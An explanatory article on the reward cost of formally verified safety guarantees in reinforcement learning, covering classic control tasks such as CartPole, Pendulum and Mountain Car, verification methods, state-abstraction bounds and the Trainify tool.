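# The Performance Cost of Formal Guarantees in Safe Reinforcement Learning on Classic Control Tasks

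## Reinforcement learning, formal guarantees and the classic control tasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of the current situation, picks an action and collects a numerical reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The result is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell by looking at its weights whether it will ever let a pole fall or drive a cart off its track. Simulations provide some evidence, but only about the situations that came up in them.

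Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep learning systems out of bad situations. Much of this work only makes failures rarer. A smaller part aims for a formal guarantee, which is a proof that every behaviour covered by a stated model, set of start states and time horizon satisfies a stated property, such as "the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright". To get the proof, researchers usually have to restrict the policy or train it differently, which may earn less reward than ordinary training. They have measured this effect mostly on a handful of small control problems, some of which are decades older than the neural networks now used to solve them.

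### Policies, returns and training algorithms

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write it as a tuple (S, A, T, r, γ) in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, r is the reward for each step, and γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. In the control tasks below, the state and action fully determine the next state, and only the start of each run is random.

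A policy is the rule that maps the observed state to an action. An episode is one run, from a start state until a failure, a goal or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and papers usually report its average over many episodes. Training algorithms usually maximise the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … instead, in which later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

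Five training algorithms recur in this literature. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the discounted return of each action in a short list, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) extends this to continuous actions, such as torques, by training a second network to output actions with high estimated returns. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) corrects DDPG's tendency to overestimate returns, chiefly by training two value networks and using the lower estimate. SAC (soft actor-critic) also estimates returns, but its policy samples actions from a learned distribution, and its training objective rewards keeping that distribution spread out. PPO (proximal policy optimization) updates a randomised policy directly from newly collected episodes and limits how much each update can change it. The baseline is a policy trained with one of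 these algorithms on the same task, without any guarantee.

### The tasks and their scores

CartPole, Pendulum and Mountain Car come with Gymnasium, the maintained successor to the OpenAI Gym library that older studies used. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes the library's design. The rules in the table come from the Farama Foundation's documentation pages *Cart Pole*, *Pendulum*, *Mountain Car* and *Mountain Car Continuous*.

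| Task | State | Action | Reward per step | Episode ends at | Possible return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | cart position and velocity, pole angle and angular velocity | push left or right | +1 | pole beyond 12°, cart beyond 2.4, or 500 steps | up to 500 |
| Pendulum | angle θ, angular velocity ω | torque from −2 to 2 | −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001 × torque²) | 200 steps | about −3,255 to 0 |
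| Mountain Car | position, velocity | accelerate left, right or not at all | −1 | position 0.5, or 200 steps | −200 to below 0 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | position, velocity | force from −1 to 1 | −0.1 × force², plus 100 at the goal | position 0.45, or 999 steps | −99.9 to just under 100 |

In CartPole the pole starts almost upright and the policy only has to keep it there. Competent policies reach the ceiling of 500, and two policies that both score 500 may differ a good deal in ways the score cannot show. (An older version stops at 200 steps, so a 200 in an older paper can be a perfect score.)

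Pendulum has no such ceiling in practice. Each episode starts at a random angle, and the policy must swing the pendulum up and hold it there. The policy loses reward whenever the pendulum is away from upright, so even an ideal policy averages well below zero. A pendulum that hangs motionless loses π², or about 9.87, per step, or nearly 2,000 over an episode. Scores also vary widely between episodes, because a policy loses almost no reward when the pendulum starts near the top.

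In the discrete Mountain Car, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to climb the right-hand hill directly, so it must rock back and forth to build up speed. The return is minus the number of steps, so −110 means the car took 110 steps to reach the flag. A car that never gets there scores −200. In the continuous version, a policy that does nothing scores 0, while one that uses a lot of force without reaching the goal can score as low as −99.9. A positive score therefore means the car reached the goal at least some of the time, and a score in the nineties means it did so reliably with little force.

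B1, B2 and Tora come from the literature on verifying neural network controllers. *ReachNN* (2019), which introduced a verification tool of that name, uses the following settings. A prime marks a rate of change, and u is the control input the policy chooses.

| System | Equations | Start set | Goal set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B1 | x₁′ = x₂; x₂′ = u·x₂² − x₁ | x₁ in [0.8, 0.9], x₂ in [0.5, 0.6] | x₁ in [0, 0.2], x₂ in [0.05, 0.3] |
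| B2 | x₁′ = x₂ − x₁³; x₂′ = u | x₁ and x₂ in [0.7, 0.9] | x₁ in [−0.3, 0.1], x₂ in [−0.35, 0.5] |
| Tora | x₁′ = x₂; x₂′ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃; x₃′ = x₄; x₄′ = u | a box at most 0.03 wide in each variable | x₁ in [−0.1, 0.2], x₂ in [−0.9, −0.6] |

Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside it, and the controller moves the arm to steady the cart. Studies use it with different objectives. *ReachNN* tests whether the cart reaches a goal set, while *Learning Approximate Forward Reachable Sets Using Separating Kernels* (2020) uses a controller trained to keep all four variables within [−2, 2]. *Trainify* (2022), by Jin, Tian and colleagues, which trains policies on boxes of states, requires x₁ and x₃ to stay within 1.5 of zero for a fixed number of steps.

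Scores on these three systems are harder to interpret than those on the other tasks because Jin and colleagues do not give a reward rule for them. Their averages, together with those in a later comparison on the same tasks, *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), range from about −117 to −122 on B1 and from about −21 to −29 on B2. A gap of two or three points on B2 is therefore large relative to the spread of published scores, but it has no clear physical meaning, unlike a step on Mountain Car. On Tora, every policy in the *Trainify* comparison scores 50, and every policy in the later one scores −50. The identical scores within each comparison suggest a fixed reward per step over a full-length episode. If so, the Tora score, like the CartPole score, shows little beyond whether the episode ran to its end.

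### What a verifier proves

A verifier is a program that takes a policy, a model of the system, a set of start states and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, spell out the ingredients. The next state after x is

x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

where F is the system's own motion, u(x) the output of the network, B a matrix that says how the control enters the system, δ the length of a time step, and ε a disturbance that may take any value in a stated set. The start states form a set I and the horizon is T steps. Two properties then matter. The avoid property is that at no step from 0 to T can any state reachable from I lie in the unsafe set. The reach property is that every start state in I has some step, no later than T, at which the system is inside the goal set whatever the disturbances did. People often call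 the avoid property "safety" and the reach property "liveness".

Formal guarantees differ in how long they hold. Jin and colleagues require the pendulum's angle to stay within 90 degrees of upright forever, but they require the CartPole pole to stay up only for n steps. A 500-step proof would cover a whole CartPole episode, but it would not show that a real pole stays up after that. A proof without a time limit needs something more, such as a set of states that the system provably cannot leave once inside.

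The choice of starting states can also narrow a guarantee considerably. Gymnasium's pendulum may start at any angle, so "always within 90 degrees of upright" is false at step 0 for half of the standard starts, and any proof of it must begin from a narrower set. *POLAR-Express* (2023), another verification tool tested on Mountain Car, uses start positions between −0.53 and −0.5 for what appears to be that task. These would make up 15% of Gymnasium's own range of −0.6 to −0.4. If a study proves a property from such a narrow set but averages the return over the full range, its guarantee and its score describe different sets of episodes.

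Formal guarantees also depend on the model of the system. Krasowski and colleagues require a "conformant" model, whose predicted behaviours include everything the real system can do, allowing for measurement errors and disturbances. The model can be cruder than reality as long as it predicts too many behaviours rather than too few. Jin and colleagues assume known, deterministic dynamics, which is reasonable for a simulator, but simulators also differ from one another. Their Mountain Car equations update the car's position using its old velocity, while Gymnasium's use the new one. Their goal is at 0.45, while the goal in Gymnasium's discrete version is at 0.5. These differences are tiny, but strictly speaking a proof for one version does not cover the other, and the scores are not quite interchangeable.

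### Over-approximation in one step

A verifier cannot check infinitely many states one at a time, so it computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly some it cannot. Reachability analysis repeats this computation at each step. The simplest version uses intervals, and a single step of Mountain Car, adapted from an example by Jin and colleagues, shows how it works.

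Take all states with position p between 0 and 0.2 and velocity v between 0 and 0.02, and suppose that the policy accelerates to the right with force 0.001 in all of them. In the *Trainify* equations the new position is p + v, which lies between 0 and 0.22. The new velocity is v + 0.001 − 0.0025·cos(3p). Over this range of positions cos(3p) falls from 1 to about 0.825, so the last term lies between −0.0025 and −0.0021. Adding the lower ends and then the upper ends puts the new velocity between −0.0015 and 0.0189. (Jin and colleagues print −0.0035 to 0.0165, which does not follow from their formula and looks like a slip in the illustration.)

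The new box, [0, 0.22] by [−0.0015, 0.0189], contains every state the car can be in after the step, but also some it cannot reach, such as the corner with position 0.22 and velocity −0.0015. To arrive at 0.22, the car must have started at 0.2 with velocity 0.02, which makes its new velocity 0.0189. The box includes unreachable states because the intervals give the range of each variable but not the relationship between them.

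Suppose the unsafe set is "position beyond 0.21 and velocity at or below zero". The box overlaps it, so the verifier cannot prove safety, although no real trajectory gets there. If the original box is split at velocity 0.01, the new position is at most 0.21 in the slow half and the new velocity is at least 0.0085 in the fast half. Neither half reaches the unsafe set, so the verifier can now prove safety. This kind of splitting is the core of branch-and-bound, which Akinwande and colleagues extend to a policy and its environment together, but the number of boxes grows exponentially in the worst case.

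So a verification attempt can end in three ways:

- The enclosure shares no state with the unsafe set, and the verifier has proved safety.
- The enclosure lies entirely inside the unsafe set, or the verifier finds an actual trajectory that fails, and it has proved a violation.
- The enclosure overlaps the unsafe set in part, and nothing follows.

"Not proved" therefore covers safe policies as well as unsafe ones. In *ReachNN*'s analysis of B1, plain interval bounds on the network's output made the enclosures grow until the analysis broke down by about step 25. With tighter polynomial bounds on the same network, the tool proved that every start state reaches the goal after 35 steps, so the first analysis had failed because of its bounds, not the policy. Many methods that obtain guarantees have to act on verdicts like the first one, so they may reject or alter harmless behaviour, which is one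 way a guarantee can lower the return. Krasowski and colleagues describe the provably safe actions as a subset of the safe actions, with a gap between the two that depends on the verifier.

### Formal and statistical guarantees

Papers use "verified" for claims of very different strength. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) sorts the methods along three axes, which are useful for interpreting any of the results on these tasks.

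One axis is the paradigm, formal or probabilistic. Formal methods cover every case in the model, while probabilistic methods bound the likelihood of a violation and scale better. The survey's probabilistic group includes two kinds of claim. Some methods take a model with known probabilities and prove a bound on the chance of failure. Others sample trajectories and infer a bound that holds with some stated confidence, which is a statistical guarantee. For example, if a policy runs for 100 episodes from independently drawn start states and never fails, one can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 3% of episodes. This bound does not rule out failure or identify the start states from which failure is most likely.

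Step-wise and multi-step methods differ in temporal scope. A step-wise method examines a single decision, checking whether any input in a set X can make the network output an action in a forbidden set Y. It needs no model of the environment. A multi-step method follows the policy and the environment together over time. Mountain Car has properties of both kinds. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* checks that the policy does not accelerate to the left when the car is moving right at high speed at the bottom of the valley. Jin and colleagues check that the car always eventually reaches the hilltop. A policy could pass the first check and still never leave the valley. Marzari and colleagues note more generally that a policy can behave acceptably at every step and still fail over a long run, because small errors compound.

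The last axis is the strength of the guarantee, which depends on whether a method is sound and whether it is complete. A sound method never certifies a false property, and a complete method always reaches a verdict eventually. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, as the box example shows. Adding exhaustive splitting can make such a method complete for a single network decision, but the problem is NP-hard, so the running time can increase sharply as the network grows. Most of the multi-step methods are incomplete and return some "unknown" verdicts. Marzari and colleagues also note that multi-step verification has no standardised benchmarks, which partly explains why studies on the same seven tasks choose different properties, start sets and horizons.

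### Performance cost and robustness

The performance cost of a guarantee is the baseline's return minus the guaranteed policy's return. If a baseline averages −110 on Mountain Car and a verified policy averages −115, the cost is 5, or five extra steps to the flag. The cost is sometimes negative, which means the guaranteed policy did better than the baseline.

Performance cost is measured in each task's own units of return, so its size can't be compared directly across tasks. A difference of five points is clear on Mountain Car, minor on CartPole and indistinguishable from noise on Pendulum. Percentages do not help much, since most of these returns are negative and those on the continuous Mountain Car can be positive or negative. The measure also excludes computing time, so a method that takes hours to verify a policy can still have a performance cost of zero.

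Robustness is how well the return holds up under disturbances to the observations, states or dynamics. Jin and colleagues, for instance, add zero-mean Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the state, raise σ in small steps and record the return at each level. An adversary that picks the worst disturbance of the same size at each step can lower the return far more than random noise does, so results from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable.

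Verification papers also use "robustness" to mean that the policy's action at a given step stays the same when the input changes within a small neighbourhood. A verifier can prove this property, but it does not guarantee a minimum return. For example, a policy that applies the same torque in every state has this property but is useless for balancing a pendulum.

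## Why a guarantee can lower reward, and when it need not

Requiring a proof narrows the choice of policies. Only some policies for a task are safe, meaning that they satisfy the property from every covered start state. Only some safe policies are provable with a given method, because they must have the form the method requires and its verifier must be able to complete the proof. Krasowski and colleagues describe the same nesting for single actions. Because the provable policies are a subset of all policies, a guarantee can never raise the highest achievable return. It can still raise the return that training reaches, because training rarely finds the best policy in any set.

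### Three parts of the loss

Suppose that every policy runs from the same start states, and compare the best return of any policy with the return of the policy that training and verification finally deliver. The gap splits into three parts:

best − verified = (best − best safe) + (best safe − best provable) + (best provable − verified)

The equation holds by arithmetic alone, since the intermediate returns on the right cancel. Each bracketed term is zero or positive because the sets are nested.

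- The requirement cost (best − best safe) is the loss due to the property itself. It would remain with a perfect verifier and unlimited training.
- The restriction cost (best safe − best provable) is the loss due to safe policies that the verifier cannot prove safe or that the method's policy format cannot express.
- The learning shortfall (best provable − verified) is the loss due to training that stops short of the best provable policy.

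Experiments rarely measure this gap, since nobody knows the best possible return on most tasks. They compare the verified policy with a baseline instead, and the baseline has a shortfall of its own. The measured performance cost is therefore the sum of the three parts minus the baseline's shortfall. An invented example makes the bookkeeping concrete:

| Policy | Return |
| --- | --- |
| Best of all, which is unsafe | 10 |
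| Learned baseline | 9.5 |
| Best safe | 9 |
| Best provable | 7 |
| Learned and verified | 6.8 |

The requirement cost of 1, the restriction cost of 2 and the learning shortfall of 0.2 add up to 3.2. The baseline falls 0.5 short of the best return, so the measured cost is 2.7. The baseline scores above 9, the most a safe policy can score, so it must violate the property from at least some start states. The measured cost against a safe baseline could have been at most 2.2.

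Now suppose the baseline had trained badly and reached only 6.5. The verified policy would be as good as before, but the measured cost would be −0.3. A negative measured cost therefore doesn't rule out a large restriction cost, because the baseline may have been poorly trained.

A restricted policy format can also make training easier, for instance by leaving fewer distinct situations to learn about. Training might produce a verified policy with a return of 6.8 when the best provable return is 7. If a coarser format lowered the best provable return to 6.9 but training then reached it, the verified policy would improve by 0.1, even though the loss from restricting the format would also grow by 0.1.

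A tighter verifier can reduce only the restriction cost, and longer training can reduce only the learning shortfall, so a measured cost of 2.7 does not indicate which would help. CartPole is an exception when a policy reaches the known maximum of 500. A verified policy that averages 500 over the start states its proof covers has lost nothing in any of the three ways.

### When the reward and the property agree

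The requirement cost is zero whenever at least one of the highest-scoring policies satisfies the property. In CartPole the return is simply the number of steps survived. Take the property that the pole and the cart stay within their limits for 500 steps. A policy that breaks it early from some start states scores below 500 there, so a policy that truly averages 500 must keep the pole up from practically every start state. (Gymnasium also rewards the step on which the pole falls, so a fall on exactly the 500th step would not show in the score.)

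This argument depends on the property matching the rule that ends the episode. If the property allowed only 6 degrees of tilt instead of 12, a perfect score would no longer imply safety, because a policy could swing the pole to 10 degrees and still score 500. The requirement cost would stay at zero as long as some policy could hold the pole within 6 degrees.

If a vehicle earns one point per metre and can drive at 12 metres per second, its best policy earns 1,200 points in 100 seconds. Under a property that limits it to 10 metres per second, the best safe policy earns 1,000. The requirement cost is 200 points, and better verification or training cannot recover any of it.

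A guarantee may or may not lower reward in Mountain Car, depending on the property guaranteed. The reward of −1 per step favours reaching the flag quickly, which agrees with the property that the car eventually reaches the hilltop. A speed limit could conflict with this reward. An energy calculation with Gymnasium's equations shows that the car needs a speed of roughly 0.039 on its final run through the valley to clear the hill, while the simulator allows up to 0.07. A limit of 0.05 might add some steps. A limit of 0.03 would keep the car in the valley, and the best safe return would be −200, the same as for a car that never moves.

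Sometimes no safe policy exists. In Gymnasium's pendulum, the motor can hold a motionless pendulum only up to about 24 degrees from upright. If the pendulum starts at rest at 45 degrees, it will fall past 90 degrees under any policy. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "viability kernel" for the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. For a property without a time limit, the requirement cost only makes sense if the start states lie inside this set.

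Massiani and colleagues study when the optimal policies for a reward are also safe. One of their examples is a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time on the shelf, except at the far end, where it loses nothing. If it drives off the ledge, it gains 1 point per unit of time until it hits the ground and breaks. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2, a fall that lasts one time unit and rewards that shrink by a factor of e per time unit, their formulas give a robot at the ledge a discounted return of about 0.63 for falling and −0.99 for driving to the far end. Requiring safety therefore lowers the return by a little over 1.6 from that position. It doesn't lower the return from the far end, and the two choices give equal returns about 0.55 from the ledge, so the average requirement cost depends on where the robot starts.

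A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for failure from the reward. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe and the best of the safe policies. Their proof assumes deterministic dynamics and an upper limit on the time between leaving the viability kernel and failing. In the shelf example, the penalty must exceed about 4.4. If the fall lasted three time units, the penalty would have to exceed about 39, because a later penalty counts for less in the robot's choice of action.

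The reward function also affects how large the penalty must be. Massiani and colleagues compared rewards for a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When only the target state earned a reward, any positive penalty was enough. When the satellite earned a reward near the target altitude at any velocity, the penalty had to reach 111, because some of the rewarded states led to failure. With a reward that discouraged high speed and heavy thruster use, the penalty had to reach 136.

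A large enough penalty for failure removes the requirement cost by lowering the returns of policies that fail, while the best safe policy earns the same as before. In the invented example, it would lower the best overall return from 10 to 9 and the requirement cost from 1 to 0. Two studies of the same guarantee can therefore report different performance costs if only one of them penalised failure when training its baseline. A penalty does not replace a proof, because the theorem concerns exactly optimal policies, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether it extends to approximations such as neural networks.

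### What treating similar states alike can cost

The restriction cost depends partly on how loose the verifier's over-approximations are and partly on the form of the policy. In one common form, the policy must take the same action throughout a group of states. *Trainify* imposes this restriction when it trains on boxes of states. This form is covered by the general theory of state abstraction, in which a function assigns every original state to an abstract state. If the states in one group need different actions, any policy of this form chooses the wrong action in some of them.

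Grouping states can also leave reward unchanged. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) describes a grid of 10 rows and 4 columns in which the only rewards are at the top, so moving up is always optimal. Merging each row into one abstract state reduces 40 states to 10 and loses no reward.

Their main theorem covers states that are similar without being identical. Let Q*(s, a) be the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose that an abstraction groups two states only if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. Each abstract state then gets rewards and transition probabilities averaged over its members, which defines a smaller decision problem. Abel and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for the smaller problem, applied to the original one, loses at most

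2ε / (1 − γ)²

in discounted return from any start state. The proof has three steps:

1. Averaging introduces an error of at most ε at each step, and these errors add up over the discounted future, so the smaller problem's action values differ from the true ones by at most ε/(1 − γ).
2. The policy may overestimate the action it chooses and underestimate the best one by that amount each, so a single choice loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
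3. The policy can lose this much at every step, and discounting the repeated losses contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1. No policy can then earn more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is trivial once it reaches that value. At γ = 0.99, the maximum is 100 and the bound is 20,000ε, so the bound is nontrivial only when ε is below 0.005.

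A small discounted loss can correspond to a large drop in the scores that papers report. A CartPole policy that drops the pole after 400 steps instead of 500 loses 100 points of undiscounted return, but only about 1.1 points of discounted return at γ = 0.99. To exclude a loss of that size, the abstraction would need an ε below about 0.00006.

Abel and colleagues measured much smaller losses than the bound allows. In Taxi, a grid task about picking up and delivering passengers, abstractions with ε = 0.02 lost no reward, although with their γ of 0.95 the bound would have allowed a loss of 16 out of a maximum of 20. The return fell sharply beyond an ε of about 0.025, which they attribute to the task having a goal. Once the abstraction merges states that the policy must distinguish to reach the goal, the policy earns nothing. In randomly generated tasks, which have many nearly optimal policies,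 the return declined smoothly. Mountain Car also has a goal, so its returns should resemble Taxi's, with little or no loss up to some box width and a sharp drop beyond it.

These experiments show how much an abstraction can save, but they don't provide a way to find one, because Abel and colleagues solved each task first and then used the solution to group the states. Someone who already has the exact Q* values doesn't need an abstraction to find a good policy, though a verifier might still benefit from one.

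Grouping states by their immediate rewards and transition probabilities avoids this circularity, but the guarantee is much weaker. If rewards, and the chances of moving into each abstract state, differ by at most ε within a group, the bound becomes

2ε(1 + γ(N − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

where N is the number of original states. With only 100 states and γ = 0.99, it already has no content at ε = 0.000001, where it comes to about 198 against a maximum of 100.

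Abel's doctoral dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), shows that training may not find a good policy even when the format can express it. If an abstraction groups states only when they share the same optimal action, the format can still express the optimal policy, so it causes no loss. But the rewards and transitions within a group can differ widely, and an algorithm that learns from their averages may settle on a worse policy, a loss that counts as part of the learning shortfall.

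The bounds also don't account for safety, since they compare the abstract policy with the best of all policies, including unsafe ones. If the reward conflicts with the safety property, an abstract policy that is near-optimal under these bounds may well be unsafe. Even if it is safe, the verifier may fail to prove it.

### Why the bounds don't settle the continuous tasks

CartPole, Pendulum and Mountain Car have continuous states, so N is infinite, and so is the bound based on rewards and transitions. A computer stores each state in a finite number of bits, which makes N finite but so large that the bound is useless in practice. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the loss for infinitely many states if they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which still excludes continuous positions and angles.

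The bound based on Q* doesn't contain N, and a similar argument may well work for continuous states. But choosing the width of a box does not determine ε. Near the limit of what a CartPole policy can recover from, a slightly greater tilt can make the pole fall within a few steps instead of staying balanced for the rest of the episode. Even a narrow box across that limit therefore contains states with very different Q* values.

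Some results do apply to continuous states, but they need further assumptions. *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control* (2020) bounds the loss relative to a demonstrator, a given policy that the abstract policy imitates. If the demonstrator is poor, the abstract policy can satisfy the bound and still be poor. The bound is also an average over states drawn from the training distribution, so it does little to limit the loss from rare start states.

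*Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning* (2025) compares the original problem with a version that divides the states into bins. Its error bounds assume that costs (negative rewards) and transition probabilities change at a limited rate as the state changes. The change in transition probabilities is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

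The standard control tasks violate the condition on transitions because they have no noise. If two nearby states lead with certainty to different next states, the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is at its maximum, however close those next states are. *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021) identifies systems that meet the condition, in which the dynamics change at a limited rate and the next state is subject to noise with a smooth enough density. Adding such noise to CartPole's motion could meet the condition, but it would also change the task and the property a verifier has to prove.

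Weak continuity is a less demanding condition that only requires nearby states to have nearby distributions of next states. Pendulum's noiseless motion satisfies it. CartPole and Mountain Car violate it where an episode ends, since a state just inside the limit and one just outside have completely different futures. Even for Pendulum, continuity alone is not enough to calculate a box width that keeps the loss below a chosen number.

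*Approximations and Learning for Continuous State and Action MDPs* (2023), which studies long-run average cost, shows that, under its conditions, sufficiently fine bins make the error as small as desired. It recommends choosing bins within which costs and transitions vary little, so boxes of equal width may be a poor choice. A designer could instead use narrow boxes where small changes in state matter and wide ones elsewhere. Halving the width of every box in each of CartPole's four dimensions would produce 16 times as many boxes to learn a policy over and to verify.

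## Training on abstract states

Jin and colleagues presented Trainify at the 2022 Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV). The tool trains policies that take the same action in every state within a box. They tested it on Mountain Car, Pendulum, CartPole, B1, B2 and Tora and concluded that it provides guarantees "without sacrificing system performance". However, their own results show a small performance loss on B2, and another group later measured a large one on Pendulum.

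### The training loop

Trainify alternates between training a policy, trying to verify it and refining the boxes:

1. It cuts the range of each state variable into equal intervals. Each combination of intervals is a box, or abstract state, and the interval widths are the granularity.
2. At each training step it looks up the box that contains the current state and feeds the box's lower and upper bounds to the network. A Mountain Car network therefore has four inputs instead of two, and a network for n variables has 2n.
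3. The network outputs an action, and the simulator applies it to the exact state. Rewards and weight updates work as in ordinary DQN or DDPG.
4. After a round of training, Trainify builds a finite transition system in which the boxes are the nodes. A model checker, a program that searches such systems exhaustively, then tests the property.
5. If the test fails, the model checker returns boxes where the property does not hold. Trainify splits them and resumes training. It stops once it has proved every property.

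The policy's input is coarse, but the physics still runs on exact states, so the returns that Jin and colleagues report come from the original task, not a simplified copy. The coarse input does make training harder in one respect. Two pendulums in the same box receive the same torque but may move into different boxes, so a deterministic task appears partly random when only the boxes are observed.

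### From boxes to a proof

Trainify builds the transition system starting from the box that contains the start state. It queries the network once for the action, computes an interval that encloses the next value of each variable, and adds a transition to every box that this enclosure overlaps. It repeats this for each new box until there are none left.

The Mountain Car step worked through earlier is one such transition. Accelerating right from the box with position 0 to 0.2 and velocity 0 to 0.02 led to an enclosure with position 0 to 0.22 and velocity −0.0015 to 0.0189. If all boxes have the same size, the enclosure overlaps four of them, which combine the position ranges 0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4 with the velocity ranges −0.02 to 0 and 0 to 0.02. Jin and colleagues print a slightly different velocity range, but it overlaps the same four boxes, so the mistake makes no difference on this grid.

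One of the four transitions leads from the box back to itself, so the transition system contains a path that stays in the box forever. If the car might enter this box, the model checker therefore can't prove that it eventually reaches the hilltop. In the actual dynamics, the car can't stay in the box for long, because gravity there outweighs the engine and the car loses at least 0.001 of velocity per step. Its velocity turns negative within about 20 steps, unless the car has already left on the right.

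An earlier version of the method had a similar problem. In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to prove that whenever the pendulum's angle is at or below zero, its angular velocity eventually becomes zero or positive. The check failed, which they attribute to over-approximation adding successor boxes with negative angular velocity.

Splitting boxes removes many spurious transitions, but Trainify splits a box only along the variables that the property mentions. For the hilltop property, it would split the position interval into 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2 and leave the velocity interval unchanged. This limits the number of boxes. In CartPole, where the property mentions only position and angle, a split produces 4 smaller boxes instead of 16.

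In the Mountain Car example, however, splitting by position would never remove the loop. In Trainify's equations, a car at rest keeps its position for the next step, and its velocity changes by at most 0.0035 per step. A box with velocities from 0 to 0.02 therefore always overlaps its own successors, whatever the policy does. Since the car starts at rest, the hilltop property would fail at the first box. To prove the property, Trainify must start with much narrower velocity intervals than those in the illustration.

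Jin and colleagues write their properties in ACTL, a logic for statements about all paths, such as "on every path, the angle always stays within 90 degrees" or "on every path, the car eventually reaches the hilltop". Every real transition corresponds to a transition between boxes, so a property that holds on all paths through the boxes also holds for all real runs from the covered start states. A check can fail because of a path that no real run follows, but Trainify splits the box without testing whether the counterexample is real. Jin and colleagues accept the extra rounds of training and verification because, they say, the finer boxes also improve performance.

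Trainify can also shrink the transition system by dropping variables that don't appear in the property. For the pendulum's angle limit, this merges all boxes with the same angle interval. Merging adds spurious paths but removes no real ones, so a proof on the smaller system is still valid. Merging doesn't help with the hilltop property, because the car rocks back and forth over the same positions and a system that records only position is full of loops.

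The proof also relies on correct enclosures, which Trainify computes with an optimiser from the general scientific computing library SciPy. If the optimiser stopped short of the true maximum or minimum, the enclosure would leave out reachable states and the proof would have a gap. This is unlikely to matter much in small boxes, where the dynamics vary little, but arithmetic with explicit error bounds would give a stronger guarantee.

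### Network size and the number of boxes

The verifier needs one action per box and never analyses the network's weights, so a larger network only makes each query slightly slower. On Mountain Car, Trainify took 26.8 seconds per round to check the hilltop property for a network with two layers of 16 neurons, and 29.1 seconds with two layers of 200. For the baselines, Jin and colleagues used Verisig 2.0, a reachability tool that has to approximate the network itself. Its time rose from 45.5 to 3,709 seconds, or just over an hour.

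The main limit is the number of boxes. CartPole's position ranges from −2.4 to 2.4 and its angle from about −0.21 to 0.21 radians. Dividing both into intervals of width 0.001 gives 4,800 position intervals and 420 angle intervals, or about 2 million combinations. Dividing each of the two velocities into only 1,000 intervals would raise the total to about 2 trillion.

The verifier visits only the boxes that the policy can reach according to the enclosures, which are usually a tiny fraction. In the 2021 study, Jin and colleagues used a Mountain Car grid with widths of 0.00001 in position and 0.000001 in velocity. Over Gymnasium's full range this comes to about 25 billion boxes, of which the search visited 1.3 million. Their results for four tasks, including a platoon of four cars that must not collide, show how quickly the work still grows:

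| Task | Variables | Start states covered | Boxes visited | Time | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, angle within 90° | 2 | angle and angular velocity from 0 to 0.01 | 1,100 | 2 s | proved |
| Mountain Car, reaches the flag | 2 | position −0.5001 to −0.5, at rest | 1.3 million | 1,154 s | proved |
| CartPole, stays within limits | 4 | every variable from 0 to 0.01 | 10 million | 14,869 s | stopped early, no violation found |
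| Four-car platoon, no collision | 7 | seven intervals, 0.01 or 0.1 wide | 10 million | 21,562 s | stopped early, no violation found |

The searches on CartPole and the platoon stopped at a preset limit of 10 million boxes, and Jin and colleagues describe the results as partial. An unfinished search can't show that the pole stays up forever, but it covers all runs up to some number of steps because it explores the boxes in order of their distance from the start. The study does not report that number.

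The proofs also cover very small sets of starting states. The Mountain Car proof covers 1/2000 of the range of positions where Gymnasium starts the car. The Pendulum proof starts with the pendulum almost upright and motionless, so it does not cover the swing-up, where an ordinary episode loses most of its reward.

Verification takes longer when it allows for disturbances. When Jin and colleagues let the car's position deviate by up to 0.0001 at every step, the search visited 3.9 million boxes instead of 1.3 million and took about an hour instead of 20 minutes. The search still proved both Mountain Car properties.

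A further experiment on CartPole distinguishes the granularity needed for a good return from that needed for a proof. Jin and colleagues trained policies on several grids and checked two angle limits, with a search limit of 1 million boxes. The angle limits were π/15 (about 0.209 radians), which is CartPole's 12-degree limit, and a slightly looser 0.22 radians. The widths below are for position, velocity, angle and angular velocity.

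| Widths | Limit of 0.209 | Limit of 0.22 | Boxes visited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | failed | failed | 450,000 |
| 0.001, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | failed | proved | 510,000 |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.01 | failed | proved | 350,000 |
| 0.001 throughout | unfinished | unfinished | 1,000,000 |

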